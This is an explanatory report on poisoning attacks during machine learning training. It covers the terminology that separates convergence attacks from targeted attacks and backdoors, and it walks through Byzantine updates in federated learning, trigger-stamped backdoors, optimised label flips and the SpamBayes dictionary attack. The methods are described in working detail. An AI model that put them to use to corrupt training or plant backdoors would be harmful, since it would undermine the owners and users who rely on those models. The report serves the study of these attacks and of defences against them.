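# Training-time poisoning: attacks that stop a model from learning and attacks that plant chosen errors

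## What is a poisoning attack, and where does it enter training?

A machine learning model learns its behaviour from examples instead of following a programmer's rules. A poisoning attack interferes with that training. The attacker may add bad examples to the data, submit corrupted changes to the model's parameters, or tamper with the training code. Some attackers want a model that works badly for everyone, while others want one that works well except for errors they choose.

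Poisoning attacks are older than the current generation of AI. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), dates the first known one to 2006, when researchers misled a system that generated detection signatures for computer worms. Attacks on spam filters followed in 2008.

Poisoning changes the model's parameters, while an attack on a finished model changes only its inputs, for instance by altering pixels so that the model misclassifies a stop sign as a speed limit sign. A backdoor attack needs access at both stages, since the attacker plants a rule during training and triggers it later with a marked input. It counts as poisoning because of the first step.

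### Training a small classifier

In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusager (2026) built several small image classifiers in order to poison them. One set classifies handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection. The training data are 8,000 images, each a 28 by 28 grid of grey values (784 numbers) labelled with the digit from 0 to 9 that it shows.

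Logistic regression is the simplest of their models to describe. For each of the ten digits, it multiplies each of the 784 numbers by a weight and adds up the results, plus a constant. It then converts the ten totals into ten probabilities. Training means finding good values for the 7,840 weights and ten constants.

To do that, the training program needs a measure of how wrong the model currently is. This is the loss. A common choice, cross-entropy, takes the probability that the model gave to the correct label and returns the negative of its logarithm. If the model gives a "7" a probability of 0.9 of being a 7, the loss on that image is about 0.1; if it gives 0.01, the loss is about 4.6. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) writes the quantity to minimise as the average over all n training examples:

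f(w) = (1/n) × [f₁(w) + f₂(w) + … + fₙ(w)]

Here w stands for all the weights together and fᵢ for the loss on example i. Gradient descent lowers this average step by step. The gradient, written ∇f(w), gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so the program moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction and repeats:

new w = old w − η × ∇f(w)

The factor η is the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. Computing the full average at every step is slow for large datasets, so programs mostly use stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from one randomly drawn example or a small batch. The estimate equals the full gradient on average.

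Poisoned data also affects the weights through this average. If an attacker supplied 400 of the 8,000 images, 400 terms of the sum push the weights in directions that the attacker influenced, and the formula does not distinguish those terms from the terms for clean images.

Training converges when the loss settles at a stable minimum. *Linear regression*, an exercise in Google's machine learning course, lets students watch this as they fit a line to fuel-efficiency data. With a learning rate of 0.03, the error settles at 2.67 after about half a minute. With a rate near 0.00001, it is still falling slowly after several minutes. With a rate of 1, it fluctuates above 300 and never settles.

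That last behaviour is divergence or close to it. A one-variable example shows how it happens. The function x² has its minimum at x = 0 and its gradient is 2x. With a learning rate of 1.1, each step multiplies x by 1 − 2.2, or −1.2, so x jumps over the minimum and lands further away on the other side. Starting from 10, x reaches 61.9 after ten steps, the figure given in *Dive into Deep Learning*.

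Training can also settle on poor weights when the loss function has many dips of different depths, because gradient descent can stop in a shallow one. The loss stops falling and the run looks finished, although much better weights exist. Logistic regression doesn't have this problem because its loss surface is a single bowl. But poisoned data can still shift the bottom of the bowl. The program then finds the exact minimum of the average loss over the poisoned data, and those weights work poorly on clean digits.

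### Measuring the result

Google's *Datasets*, another page of the same course, recommends testing a model on examples it was not trained on, because a model can do well on its training examples and badly on everything else. The usual method is to keep part of the original collection out of training. Practitioners often divide this held-out part into a validation set for choosing settings and a test set for the final evaluation. For poisoning, the two serve much the same purpose, so "validation set" can refer to either.

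Clean accuracy is the share of unmanipulated inputs that the model classifies correctly. Khan and Abusager's unpoisoned logistic regression model correctly classified 1,801 of 2,000 held-out digit images, or 90.05%. That figure is the baseline for judging any damage.

The attack success rate measures how often the attacker gets the output they wanted. In one of their experiments, Khan and Abusager stamped a white 3×3-pixel square into the bottom-right corner of some training images and relabelled those images as zeros. The square is the trigger, the pattern that activates the backdoor. After training, they stamped it onto held-out digits other than zero and measured how many the model classified as zero. At 5% poisoning, the lowest rate they tried, the attack success rate for logistic regression was 98.56%. When the attacker picks particular inputs in advance and uses no trigger, the rate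 is the share of those inputs for which the model gives the output the attacker planned.

Anyone with labelled examples can compute clean accuracy, but computing the attack success rate requires knowing the trigger or the chosen inputs. Normally only the attacker, or a researcher playing the attacker, knows these.

### Training spread over many devices

So far one party has held all the data and run all the steps. Federated learning splits the work between a server and participants such as phones. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google proposed it in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016) for data such as photos and typed messages, which are useful for training but too private to collect centrally. In each round of training, the server sends the current weights to a random selection of participants. Each phone trains for a while on its own data,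 which never leave the phone, and sends back an update. The server then combines the updates into new weights for the next round.

Desai, Ozdayi and Kantarcioglu (2020), in *BlockFLA*, give the server's step in a general form:

new weights = old weights + η × (combined updates)

An update is the difference between the weights a participant ended with and the weights it received. The factor η is now the server's learning rate, which is separate from the learning rate each phone uses in its own training. *Adaptive Federated Optimization* (2020) makes this distinction explicit by giving the server and the phones their own optimisers.

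The server can combine the updates in different ways, but the standard method is an average weighted by the amount of data each participant has. Suppose a model weight is 0.50 and three phones, with 100, 200 and 100 examples, return changes of +0.10, +0.04 and −0.02. The weighted average is +0.04. With a server learning rate of 1, the model weight moves to 0.54, and with a rate of 0.5, it moves to 0.52. At a rate of 1, this is the original method of McMahan and colleagues, in which the new model is the weighted average of the participants' models.

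Rounds can continue indefinitely as new participants join. Desai and colleagues note that training can also stop once the model reaches a target, such as a given accuracy on a validation set that the server keeps.

### Who can reach the training process

**Training data** is the most exposed entry point because so many people can write to it. *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of poisoning research by Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), notes that gathering and labelling data is slow and costly, so many organisations take data from outside sources they cannot vouch for. Anyone who can publish to those sources is a potential attacker, and Vassilev and colleagues report that someone with limited money could control a fraction of the public datasets used in training. This attacker controls only the data. A typical example is the attacker in *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack*, a 2026 paper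 on backdoors in image classifiers, who contaminates a public dataset but has no access to the training procedure, the architecture or the finished model.

Users can also poison a service that keeps learning from them, and Vassilev and colleagues list three cases from outside the laboratory. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay in 2016 after it had spent less than a day learning from people on Twitter. Around the same time, spammers sent millions of emails to try to corrupt Gmail's spam filter. Attackers also submitted slightly varied samples of a ransomware family through a virus-sharing platform so that VirusTotal, a malware-checking service, would misclassify the family. All three systems kept learning from new submissions after release, so these cases are better evidence about continuous learning than about datasets that a company collects once and then freezes.

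Some training data are hard for an attacker to tamper with. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, rule out data poisoning where an organisation generates its own data or, for example, takes its training images from secure cameras.

**Parameter updates.** In federated learning, the plausible attacker is a participant, either the owner of a phone running modified software or someone whose malware has taken over other people's phones. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) describes an attacker who controls the local data, the local learning rate and the number of training passes, and who can edit the weights before sending them in. The attacker can also change tactics from round to round, but can't control how the server combines updates or what honest participants do.

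An attacker who writes the update directly has far more influence over the model than one who feeds bad data to an unmodified training program. In a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed 8 compromised participants to make the model give the planted answer half the time, while an attack through the participants' data alone needed 400. The server also has trouble detecting the attack because it never sees the training data, and some systems add secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals only the combined update.

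**Training code.** Few organisations write all of their own training software. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov describe industrial codebases that combine modules from commercial vendors, open-source projects with dozens of contributors, and in-house code that passes through outside build tools. A malicious contributor to any of these could alter the few lines that compute the loss. In 2020, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov examined three popular open-source repositories and found that the tests checked the dimensions of the loss but not its values.

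An attacker who compromises training code has it run on someone else's machines, on data the attacker has never seen, and may never get access to the resulting model. *Deep Learning Backdoors* (2020) considers companies that train on private data on their own premises, with only trusted administrators involved. These companies have shut out data poisoners and outside trainers, but compromised code can still get in.

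An outsourced trainer has the most power. A customer without enough computing capacity hands over a dataset and gets back a model, but never learns what data the trainer really used. Someone who publishes a trained model for others to adapt is in a similar position. As Cinà and colleagues observe, however, the customer can check the model on a separate validation set, so a dishonest trainer has to return a model accurate enough to pass.

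### What an attacker can and cannot do

Researchers state an attacker's limits in advance, because a result means little without them. One limit is the share of the data or participants the attacker controls. Khan and Abusager poisoned 5%, 10% and 20% of their training images (400, 800 and 1,600 images). Cinà and colleagues class anything up to 10% as small and anything up to 30% as medium. These percentages are hard to compare across datasets of different sizes, since a tenth of a small research dataset is a few hundred files, while a tenth of a billion-image collection would be a hundred million.

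An attacker may also be limited to changing only the labels, which is called a label-flip attack, or only the images, which is called a clean-label attack. In a clean-label attack, the labels remain correct and the changes to the images are usually too slight for a person to notice. This restriction matches real arrangements. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of malware detection, where anyone may submit a file and antivirus software assigns the label. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) expresses these limits mathematically, with one budget for changes to the inputs and one for changes to the labels. Setting the label budget to zero gives a clean-label attack, and setting the input budget to zero gives a label-flip attack. The paper also allows for a stronger attacker who can replace whole data points.

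Attackers also differ in how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, including the training data and the model's architecture. Few real attackers know this much, but the assumption is useful for testing a defence against the worst case. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals, and a gray-box attacker falls in between, knowing, for example, the architecture but not the weights. Attackers can often work around missing knowledge by collecting similar data, training a substitute model, and designing poison against the substitute in the hope that it will also work on the real target. According to Cinà and colleagues, most black-box poisoning works this way. They add that some attacks also depend on knowing which inputs the model will face later. To have one particular photograph misread, the attacker generally needs that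 photograph, or something very close to it, before training begins.

The white-square attack on the digit classifier needs almost none of this. Khan and Abusager picked images at random, added a white square to each and changed their labels. The same method worked on all three types of model they tried. The attacker instead needs to be able to write to the training set, change labels there, and later put a white square on the images that the model is meant to misread.

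## How are the two kinds of attack told apart?

Researchers took their vocabulary for poisoning from computer security, where the typical learning system of the 2000s was a filter that sorted inputs into hostile and harmless. Such a filter can let something hostile through (a false negative), such as spam that reaches the inbox, or block something harmless (a false positive), such as a genuine message that lands in the spam folder. Several terms now in common use originally described these two errors but have since changed meaning.

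### Three axes

Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) sorted attacks by three properties in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* Their running example was a system that labels each event on a network as normal or as an intrusion.

- Influence: a causative attack changes the training process through the training data, while an exploratory attack leaves training alone and probes the finished model.
- Specificity: a targeted attack concerns one input or a small set, while an indiscriminate attack has a looser goal, such as any false negative at all. The two are ends of a continuous range.
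- Security violation: an integrity attack gets intrusions labelled as normal, while an availability attack causes so many errors of both sorts that the system becomes effectively unusable.

Poisoning attacks are the causative ones. The other two properties describe what the attacker wants and can occur in any combination. For example, an availability attack can be targeted, making the system unusable for one person or service.

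Four years later, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, moved the example to spam and narrowed one definition. An availability attack now caused denial of service, "usually via false positives". The filter itself did the damage by turning away harmless input. With two options on each of three axes, they counted at least eight classes of attack, four of them causative:

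| | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted | One particular spam message gets through | The filter blocks one particular genuine message |
| Indiscriminate | Any of several spam messages gets through | The filter blocks genuine mail broadly |

In their integrity example, a spammer plans to send "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" While the filter is still collecting training data, the spammer sends harmless mail that says "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that looks only at individual words can't distinguish the two messages, so it learns to classify the sales pitch as harmless. In their availability example, the attacker sends spam padded with words from ordinary correspondence, so the filter learns to associate those words with spam. A dishonest merchant might want this result to cut off a competitor's customers.

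Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) returned to the broad 2006 wording, in which an availability attack causes errors of both kinds and makes the system unusable. A few lines later, however, they still explain the term by describing harmless inputs blocked as false positives. The definition of "availability" therefore went from broad to narrow and back within five years, among a largely overlapping group of authors. The difference matters for small attacks. Blocking a single email is clearly an availability attack under the narrow 2010 wording, but it hardly makes a filter unusable, as the broad wording requires. Huang, Joseph and colleagues also added a third violation, privacy, for attacks that extract confidential information from the model.

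### More than two classes

False positives and false negatives make sense for a filter but not for a digit classifier, which can misclassify each image in nine ways. Barreno and colleagues had left this case for future work. Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017) addressed it in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* and added a property called error specificity. An error-specific attacker wants an input classified as one particular wrong class, while an error-generic attacker accepts any wrong class. They also described integrity and availability violations without referring to false positives and false negatives. In an integrity violation, malicious activity escapes detection while the system otherwise works normally. In an availability violation, normal functions suffer, for example because the overall error rate rises.

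The new property revealed that "targeted" was being used in two senses. Some authors were already using it for attacks that aim at a specific wrong class, whereas in the older scheme it meant an attack on specific inputs. An attack meant to make every digit read as a zero is targeted in the first sense but indiscriminate in the second. Muñoz-González and colleagues warned about the confusion in a footnote, as did Biggio and Roli (2017) in *Wild Patterns*, and both kept the older meaning, as this report does below.

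### From three axes to one contrast

Cinà and colleagues nominally kept all three of these properties (violation, attack specificity and error specificity), but they sorted the poisoning literature into three groups and tied each group to one violation. Indiscriminate poisoning violates availability, while targeted poisoning and backdoor poisoning violate integrity. They illustrate the groups with a model that distinguishes stop signs from speed limit signs. Indiscriminate poison rotates the boundary between the two classes, so the model misclassifies stop signs in general. Targeted poison bends the boundary around one stop sign and leaves the rest alone. Backdoor poison makes the model misclassify any stop sign that carries the trigger.

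The NIST taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, credits this scheme as its inspiration. It has sections on availability, targeted, backdoor and model poisoning. Model poisoning is named for the attacker's access (control of the model's parameters) rather than the aim, so a model poisoning attack can also belong under any of the other three headings.

NIST also changed the definitions again. An availability attack now disrupts other people's timely and reliable access to a service, which is closer to the ordinary meaning in IT security and includes attacks that only slow a model down. An integrity attack makes a model produce the predictions the attacker wants. In the NIST report, Vassilev and colleagues list under availability poisoning some attacks on detectors that guard industrial control systems, where the poison causes the detector to miss real attacks later. Barreno and colleagues would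 have classed these as integrity attacks because they cause false negatives.

Researchers who study distributed training draw a similar contrast under different names. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) divides malicious aims into "convergence prevention", where the attacker only wants to keep the server from reaching good accuracy, and "backdooring". It calls the first "not very interesting" because the attacker gains nothing from it later and the server will notice.

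Desai and colleagues (2020) divide training-time attacks into targeted and untargeted, and define the untargeted ones as attempts to make the model settle in a poor minimum or diverge completely. They write that untargeted attacks "have been also referred as *convergence attacks*", which implies that others had already used the term, but they cite no source. Ozdayi and Kantarcioglu (2021), in *The Impact of Data Distribution on Fairness and Robustness in Federated Learning*, repeat the passage almost word for word, again without a source. Because both also co-wrote the 2020 paper, the two appearances are weak evidence that the term was in wide use. It may have come from a similar 2019 phrase, "convergence prevention".

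The name "convergence attack" is slightly misleading, because a successful one often lets training converge. Baruch and colleagues recount a 2018 objection by El Mhamdi and co-authors to a defence whose designers had proved that training would converge under it. The objection was that the proof offered little protection, because the parameters could converge to a useless model.

*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) still distinguishes "untargeted data poisoning", which lowers performance across many inputs, from "targeted backdoor poisoning", which preserves normal performance but produces the attacker's output when a trigger appears.

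### The two objectives

In both kinds of attack, the attacker chooses the poison but someone else trains the model on it, and the attacker can judge the poison only by its effect on the trained model. Cinà and colleagues, following Muñoz-González and colleagues, write this as a bilevel problem, meaning one optimisation nested inside another.

| | Convergence attack | Targeted attack |
|---|---|---|
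| Outer problem: the attacker chooses P to | maximise L(V, w\*) | minimise L(V, w\*) + L(T, w\*) |
| Inner problem: training finds | w\* = the w that minimises L_train(D ∪ P, w) | w\* = the w that minimises L_train(D ∪ P, w) |

The symbols are as follows:

- D is the clean training data, P is the attacker's poisoned examples, and D ∪ P is the two pooled together. P has to stay within the attacker's limits.
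- w stands for the model's weights, and w\* for the weights that training ends with. Since training uses P, a different P gives a different w\*.
- L_train is the loss that training minimises, sometimes with an added penalty that discourages complicated models. L is the loss of the finished model on some other set of examples.
- V is a clean validation set. The attacker usually can't see the victim's, so V is the attacker's own stand-in for it.
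- T is the set of inputs that the attacker wants the model to get wrong, each with the label that the attacker wants the model to give.

The labels in T are deliberately false, so a low loss on T means the model gives the attacker's answers. Both outer problems include L(V, w\*), but the convergence attacker raises it and the targeted attacker keeps it low.

In an invented example, a digit classifier has an average loss of 0.3 on clean images, and T contains a single image of a 7 that the attacker wants the model to read as a 1. Before poisoning, the model gives that image a 0.01 probability of being a 1, so its loss with the label 1 is 4.6.

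| Model after training | L(V) | L(T) | Convergence attacker's score (higher is better) | Targeted attacker's score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not poisoned | 0.3 | 4.6 | 0.3 | 4.9 |
| Ruined: gives all ten digits a probability of 0.1 on every image | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| Reads the chosen 7 as a 1 with probability 0.9, otherwise unchanged | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The ruined model is a clear success for the convergence attacker but is nearly useless to the targeted attacker. The third model gives the targeted attacker almost everything they wanted, while the convergence attacker has achieved nothing.

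The original targeted objective, from Muñoz-González and colleagues, has one term, while the version from Cinà and colleagues has two. In the original, the attacker changes the labels of the held-out examples the model should get wrong, keeps the true labels on the rest, and minimises the loss on the whole set. The idea is the same in both versions, but they can weight the chosen errors differently. If the loss is an average over 1,000 examples and the attacker has relabelled only one, that example gets a thousandth of the weight. A separate term for T gives it as much weight as all the clean examples together.

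This formulation covers fewer attacks than the definitions do because its inner problem assumes that training reaches a minimum. It describes attacks that make the model settle on poor weights, but not attacks that make training diverge, because then there is no w\* to evaluate.

It also assumes that the attacker supplies data. In distributed training, the attacker can supply parameters instead, but the two aims are the same. Baruch and colleagues first work out how far a malicious participant can shift each parameter before the server's defences discard the change. To prevent convergence, the attacker makes the largest shift in that range. To plant a backdoor, the attacker searches within the same range for parameters that produce the desired label with as little effect as possible on ordinary inputs.

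### Chosen inputs, triggers and kinds of error

Targeted attacks include chosen-input attacks and backdoors, which differ in what T contains. In a chosen-input attack, T is a fixed list of inputs, and the attacker does not have to alter them or do anything else once the poisoned model is in use. For example, the attacker might want the model to misidentify one particular person's face. In a backdoor attack, T is a sample of inputs stamped with the trigger, and the attack is meant to work on every other input with the trigger too. The attacker has to add the trigger to those inputs at test time, but can reuse the backdoor on inputs that did not exist during training.

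Not everyone draws the line in the same place. Baruch and colleagues use "backdoor" for both kinds, so in their usage a model that misclassifies one specific person has a backdoor. Desai and colleagues also treat targeted attacks and backdoors as the same thing, and one of their examples falls in between. An attacker labels all the blue birds in the training data as dogs, so that the model later does the same. The attacker neither adds the blue at test time nor picks out individual birds in advance. The attack is a backdoor if blue plumage counts as a trigger, and a chosen-input attack if blue birds count as a long list of targets. NIST calls attacks on a whole group of similar inputs "subpopulation poisoning" and discusses them under targeted poisoning.

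Error specificity is a separate property. An attacker who makes a classifier read every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2 and so on is causing specific errors, yet clean accuracy collapses. Someone trying to make a face recognition system miss one wanted person may not care whose name it returns, so that aim is error-generic but still targeted. In the formula, this attacker would maximise the loss on the wanted person's photograph with its true label, instead of minimising the loss with a false label. Muñoz-González and colleagues point out that an error-specific attack can violate integrity or availability, and can be targeted or indiscriminate.

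### Matching the names

The table lines up the terms from the main sources. The matches are approximate, especially for the oldest scheme.

| Source | Convergence attack | Chosen-input attack | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barreno and colleagues, 2010 | Causative indiscriminate availability attack | Causative targeted attack, on integrity or availability | No separate name |
| Cinà and colleagues | Indiscriminate (availability) poisoning | Targeted (integrity) poisoning | Backdoor (integrity) poisoning |
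| Vassilev and colleagues (NIST) | Availability poisoning | Targeted poisoning | Backdoor poisoning |
| Baruch and colleagues | Convergence prevention | Backdooring, or data poisoning | Backdooring, or data poisoning |
| Desai and colleagues; Ozdayi and Kantarcioglu | Untargeted attack, or convergence attack | Targeted attack, or backdoor attack | Targeted attack, or backdoor attack; the trigger is a "trojan" |
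| Wang and Luan | Untargeted poisoning, or availability attack | Integrity attack | Targeted backdoor poisoning, or integrity attack |

"Data poisoning" is the term most likely to mislead, because Baruch and colleagues use it as another name for backdooring, while NIST uses it for any attack through the training data, whatever its aim.

### What the contrast leaves out

Four of the eight classes from 2010 are exploratory and don't involve training. The modern distinction is between two of the other four, indiscriminate attacks on availability and targeted attacks on integrity. The remaining two no longer have their own names.

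Huang and colleagues describe a targeted availability attack that Chung and Mok devised against Autograph, a system that writes its own rules for blocking computer worms. The attacker's machine first scans the network, which leads Autograph to treat it as infected. It then sends packets that imitate legitimate traffic to one particular resource. Autograph learns a rule from those packets and blocks everyone's access to that resource. In current terms this is a targeted attack, since the rest of the network runs normally. The label is accurate, but it also covers an attack that lets a single intruder in. The two attacks harm different people (legitimate users in the first, the network's owner in the second) and differ in how likely someone is to complain. The same is true of the attack that makes a spam filter block one chosen message.

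The indiscriminate integrity attack doesn't fit either kind well. A spammer with hundreds of variants of one advertisement, for example, doesn't care which of them gets through, as long as one does. The spammer hasn't chosen particular inputs and doesn't want to wreck the filter.

In the 2010 scheme, Barreno and colleagues also assigned the defender a cost for every combination of input, true label and predicted label. Integrity attacks concentrate the cost on false negatives, availability attacks concentrate it on false positives, and a targeted attack concentrates it on a few inputs. An ordinary average loss over V doesn't weight errors this way, so a missed intrusion and a wrongly blocked web page raise it equally if the model was equally confident in both mistakes, although one may do the defender far more harm.

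The older scheme also had a gap, because it predates backdoors in image classifiers, which Vassilev and colleagues date to 2017. A backdoor is hard to place on the specificity axis. It seems indiscriminate because it can affect any input once the trigger is added, but it doesn't affect inputs without the trigger.

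## How does an attack stop a model from learning well?

Training improves a model through many small corrections, and a convergence attack corrupts enough of them that the model never settles on good weights. The damage depends largely on where the attacker intervenes, and tampering with parameter updates can do far more harm than tampering with training data.

### One bad update among ten

Suppose ten workers are training a model with a single weight, and the weight is too low. Nine honest workers each compute an update of about +1 from their own data. The tenth sends −19. The server takes the plain average:

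(9 × 1 − 19) / 10 = −1

With a server learning rate of 1, the weight moves down by as much as it should have moved up.

The attacker can cause other failures by sending different updates. An update of −9 brings the average to zero, so the weight doesn't change and training stalls. An update of −1,009 brings the average to −100, and a few rounds like that push the weight far outside any sensible range. The attacker can also steer the weight to a chosen bad value and hold it there by cancelling the honest workers' corrections. To anyone watching only the weight, training would then seem to have converged.

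Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that a server can't fix this by weighting the average differently. They considered any server that multiplies each update by a fixed non-zero number and adds up the results:

F = λ₁V₁ + λ₂V₂ + … + λₙVₙ

Each V is one worker's update, which in a real model is a list of perhaps millions of numbers. The plain average is the case where every λ equals 1/n. By the theorem, a single Byzantine worker, meaning one that may send anything, can make F equal any vector U.

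The proof uses S, the honest workers' total contribution, which is λ₁V₁ + … + λₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁. The attacker sends (U − S)/λₙ. The server multiplies this by λₙ to get U − S, then adds S to get U. In the example, λₙ is 0.1, S is 0.9 and the attacker wants U to be −1, so it sends (−1 − 0.9)/0.1, or −19.

Adding honest workers only changes the number the attacker must send. With 1,000 workers, 999 of them honest, that number is −1,999. Weighting each worker by its amount of data doesn't stop the attack either, and it makes the attack easier if workers report those amounts themselves. If nine honest workers report 100 examples each and the attacker claims 900, the attacker's update makes up half of the average, so the attacker only needs to send −3.

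The proof assumes that the attacker knows everyone else's updates, which the owner of one phone in a federated network would not. But a rough estimate is often enough. If the nine honest updates add up to anything between 8 and 10, sending −19 still gives an average between −1.1 and −0.9. The attack depends on a server that accepts updates of any size and combines them linearly. If the server used the median of the ten updates instead, the result would still be about +1. A value of −19 also stands out among nine values near +1, although Baruch and colleagues showed that updates within the normal spread of honest ones can do damage too.

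The theorem applies whether or not the harm is deliberate. Blanchard and colleagues mention stalled processes and unevenly distributed data as practical causes of Byzantine behaviour, and a broken machine that accidentally sends −19 does the same harm as an attacker who sends it.

### Wrong labels and crafted examples

Attackers who control only data have much less influence over a model such as the digit classifier. In logistic regression, an example's gradient for one weight is the model's error (the probability it gave minus the correct value, 0 or 1) multiplied by the pixel's value. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that product stays between −1 and 1, so no single image can produce a gradient as large as the −19. The training program then averages each image's gradient with those of thousands of others.

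The simplest attack is label flipping. Suppose a training set contains 800 sevens, and an attacker relabels 80 of them at random as ones. A model that can't tell these 80 from the rest gets the lowest loss by giving a typical seven a 0.9 probability of being a 7 and a 0.1 probability of being a 1. The model is less confident, but it still answers "7". The attacker would have to relabel more than half of the sevens to change its answer for sevens in general.

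An attacker can do more damage with the same number of flipped labels by choosing carefully which ones to flip. If the attacker relabels the 80 sevens that look most like ones, wrong labels may outnumber correct ones among such images, and the model will move its boundary. According to *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017), Xiao and Eckert treated this choice as an optimisation problem. Their algorithm searches for the flips that cause the most errors in a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that separates two classes with the widest gap it can find.

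Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, optimised the poisoned example itself. Their method works as follows:

1. Copy an example from one class and give it the other class's label.
2. Train the SVM on the clean data plus this one point.
3. Calculate how the loss on a validation set would change if the point moved slightly in each direction.
4. Move the point a small step in the direction that raises the loss fastest, then go back to step 2. Stop when the loss barely changes.

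The third step is the difficult one, because the poisoned point affects the validation loss only through the trained model. SVMs make the calculation manageable because a limited group of training examples, the support vectors, fixes the position of the boundary. While that group stays the same, the boundary shifts smoothly as the poisoned point moves. The attacker can calculate the size of the shift with a formula instead of retraining the model for every possible direction.

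Biggio and colleagues tried this on pairs of handwritten digits (7 and 1, 9 and 8, 4 and 0), with 100 training images for each pair. In the runs they show, a single poisoned image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. Each run started with an ordinary image whose label had been flipped, which on its own did much less harm. The optimised images look like blends of the two digits. For example, the foot of the 7 straightens until the figure resembles a 1.

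These conditions favoured the attacker, who knew the training data and the learning algorithm, and one image made up 1% of the training set. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, repeated the SVM attack with larger training sets while keeping the poison at 3%. Both this attack and the optimisation attack of Muñoz-González and colleagues became less effective as the sets grew. The same percentage of poison therefore tends to do less damage to a large dataset than small experiments suggest.

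### The dictionary attack

Nelson and several co-authors attacked SpamBayes, a free spam filter with more than 700,000 downloads. SpamBayes scores each word by how often it has appeared in spam and in legitimate mail, then combines the scores of the words in a message. A dictionary attack pads each spam message with an enormous list of words from ordinary correspondence.

The attack shifts the evidence from rare words the most. Suppose a surname has appeared in 5 of 500 legitimate messages and none of 500 spam messages, so it is strong evidence that a message is legitimate. After ten attack messages, the name has appeared in 10 of 510 spam messages. It is now about twice as common in spam as in legitimate mail, so the filter treats it as evidence of spam.

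The researchers trained the filter on about 1,000 messages, around ten of which (1%) came from the attacker. Without the attack, the filter classified 97% of legitimate mail correctly. The strongest version of the attack, which includes every word that might appear in the victim's mail, cut that share to 4.6%, but no real spammer has such a complete list. Two versions with more limited word lists cut it to 47% and 66%, still low enough that most people would switch the filter off.

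Ten messages could do this because each one altered the statistics of tens of thousands of words. An image in the digit classifier's training set has 784 pixels, and thousands of other images influence the same weights. The "1%" therefore represents very different amounts of influence in the two cases.

### Why neural networks are harder to ruin with data

Lu and colleagues also compared several attacks on the full MNIST digit collection and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each attack added poison equal to 3% of the training data. The label-flip attack replaced each label y with 10 − y, so that a 3 became a 7. Their own method, TGDA, trains a second network to produce poisoned images, accounting for how the victim's weights will respond. The images keep their original labels. The table gives accuracy on test images.

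| Model and dataset | No poison | Label flips | TGDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 92.35% | 90.83% | 89.56% |
| Three-layer network, MNIST | 98.04% | 97.99% | 96.54% |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 99.13% | 99.12% | 98.02% |
| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 69.44% | 68.99% | 65.15% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 94.95% | 94.79% | 89.41% |

Label flips lowered logistic regression's accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points and made almost no difference to the networks. Older optimised attacks did little better. The method of Muñoz-González and colleagues ran for 2,153 hours, roughly three months, and reduced the convolutional network's accuracy on MNIST by 0.09 points. One attack designed for SVMs slightly improved the same network.

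Part of the explanation is computational. A logistic regression model has one minimum, and the attacker can work out how a new example would move it. Training a neural network can end at many different points, so the attacker has to anticipate a whole training run to know what a poisoned image will do, and methods that assume a single minimum predict poorly. Networks may also be flexible enough to fit a few mislabelled images without changing their answers for other images, whereas a linear model must use one set of weights for all of them. This flexibility would explain the weak effect of label flips, although these accuracy figures can't distinguish between the two explanations.

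The usual measure, the drop in accuracy, also understates the harm to the networks. TGDA raised the error rate of logistic regression on MNIST from 7.65% to 10.44%, an increase of about a third. It more than doubled the error rates of both networks, from 0.87% to 1.98% for the convolutional network and from 5.05% to 10.59% for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The models were still usable, but they would no longer suit someone who needed the last few points of accuracy.

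A year later, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, asked whether researchers had not yet found good enough attacks or whether data poisoning has limits no attacker can overcome. For comparison, they used an attack that directly changes a trained model's weights by no more than a set proportion of their original size.

| Model (MNIST) | No attack | TGDA, 3% poisoned data | Weights changed by up to 50% | Weights changed by up to 100% |
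|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 92.35% | 89.56% | 69.80% | 21.48% |
| Three-layer network | 98.04% | 96.54% | 76.51% | 31.14% |
| Convolutional network | 99.13% | 98.02% | 73.24% | 12.98% |

The convolutional network lost the least accuracy to poisoned data, but its accuracy fell close to the 10% expected from random guessing when its weights were attacked directly, so its weights are not especially robust. Poisoned data moved them by 74%, further than a direct attack that lowered the network's accuracy by 26 points. But it moved them in a much less harmful direction, because poisoned data gives the attacker poor control over where the weights go.

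Lu and colleagues then worked out when poisoned data can produce a given set of bad weights. Training stops where the gradients of all the examples cancel out, so to make it stop at particular weights, the poison has to cancel the gradient of the clean data at those weights. Whether this is possible depends on the loss function.

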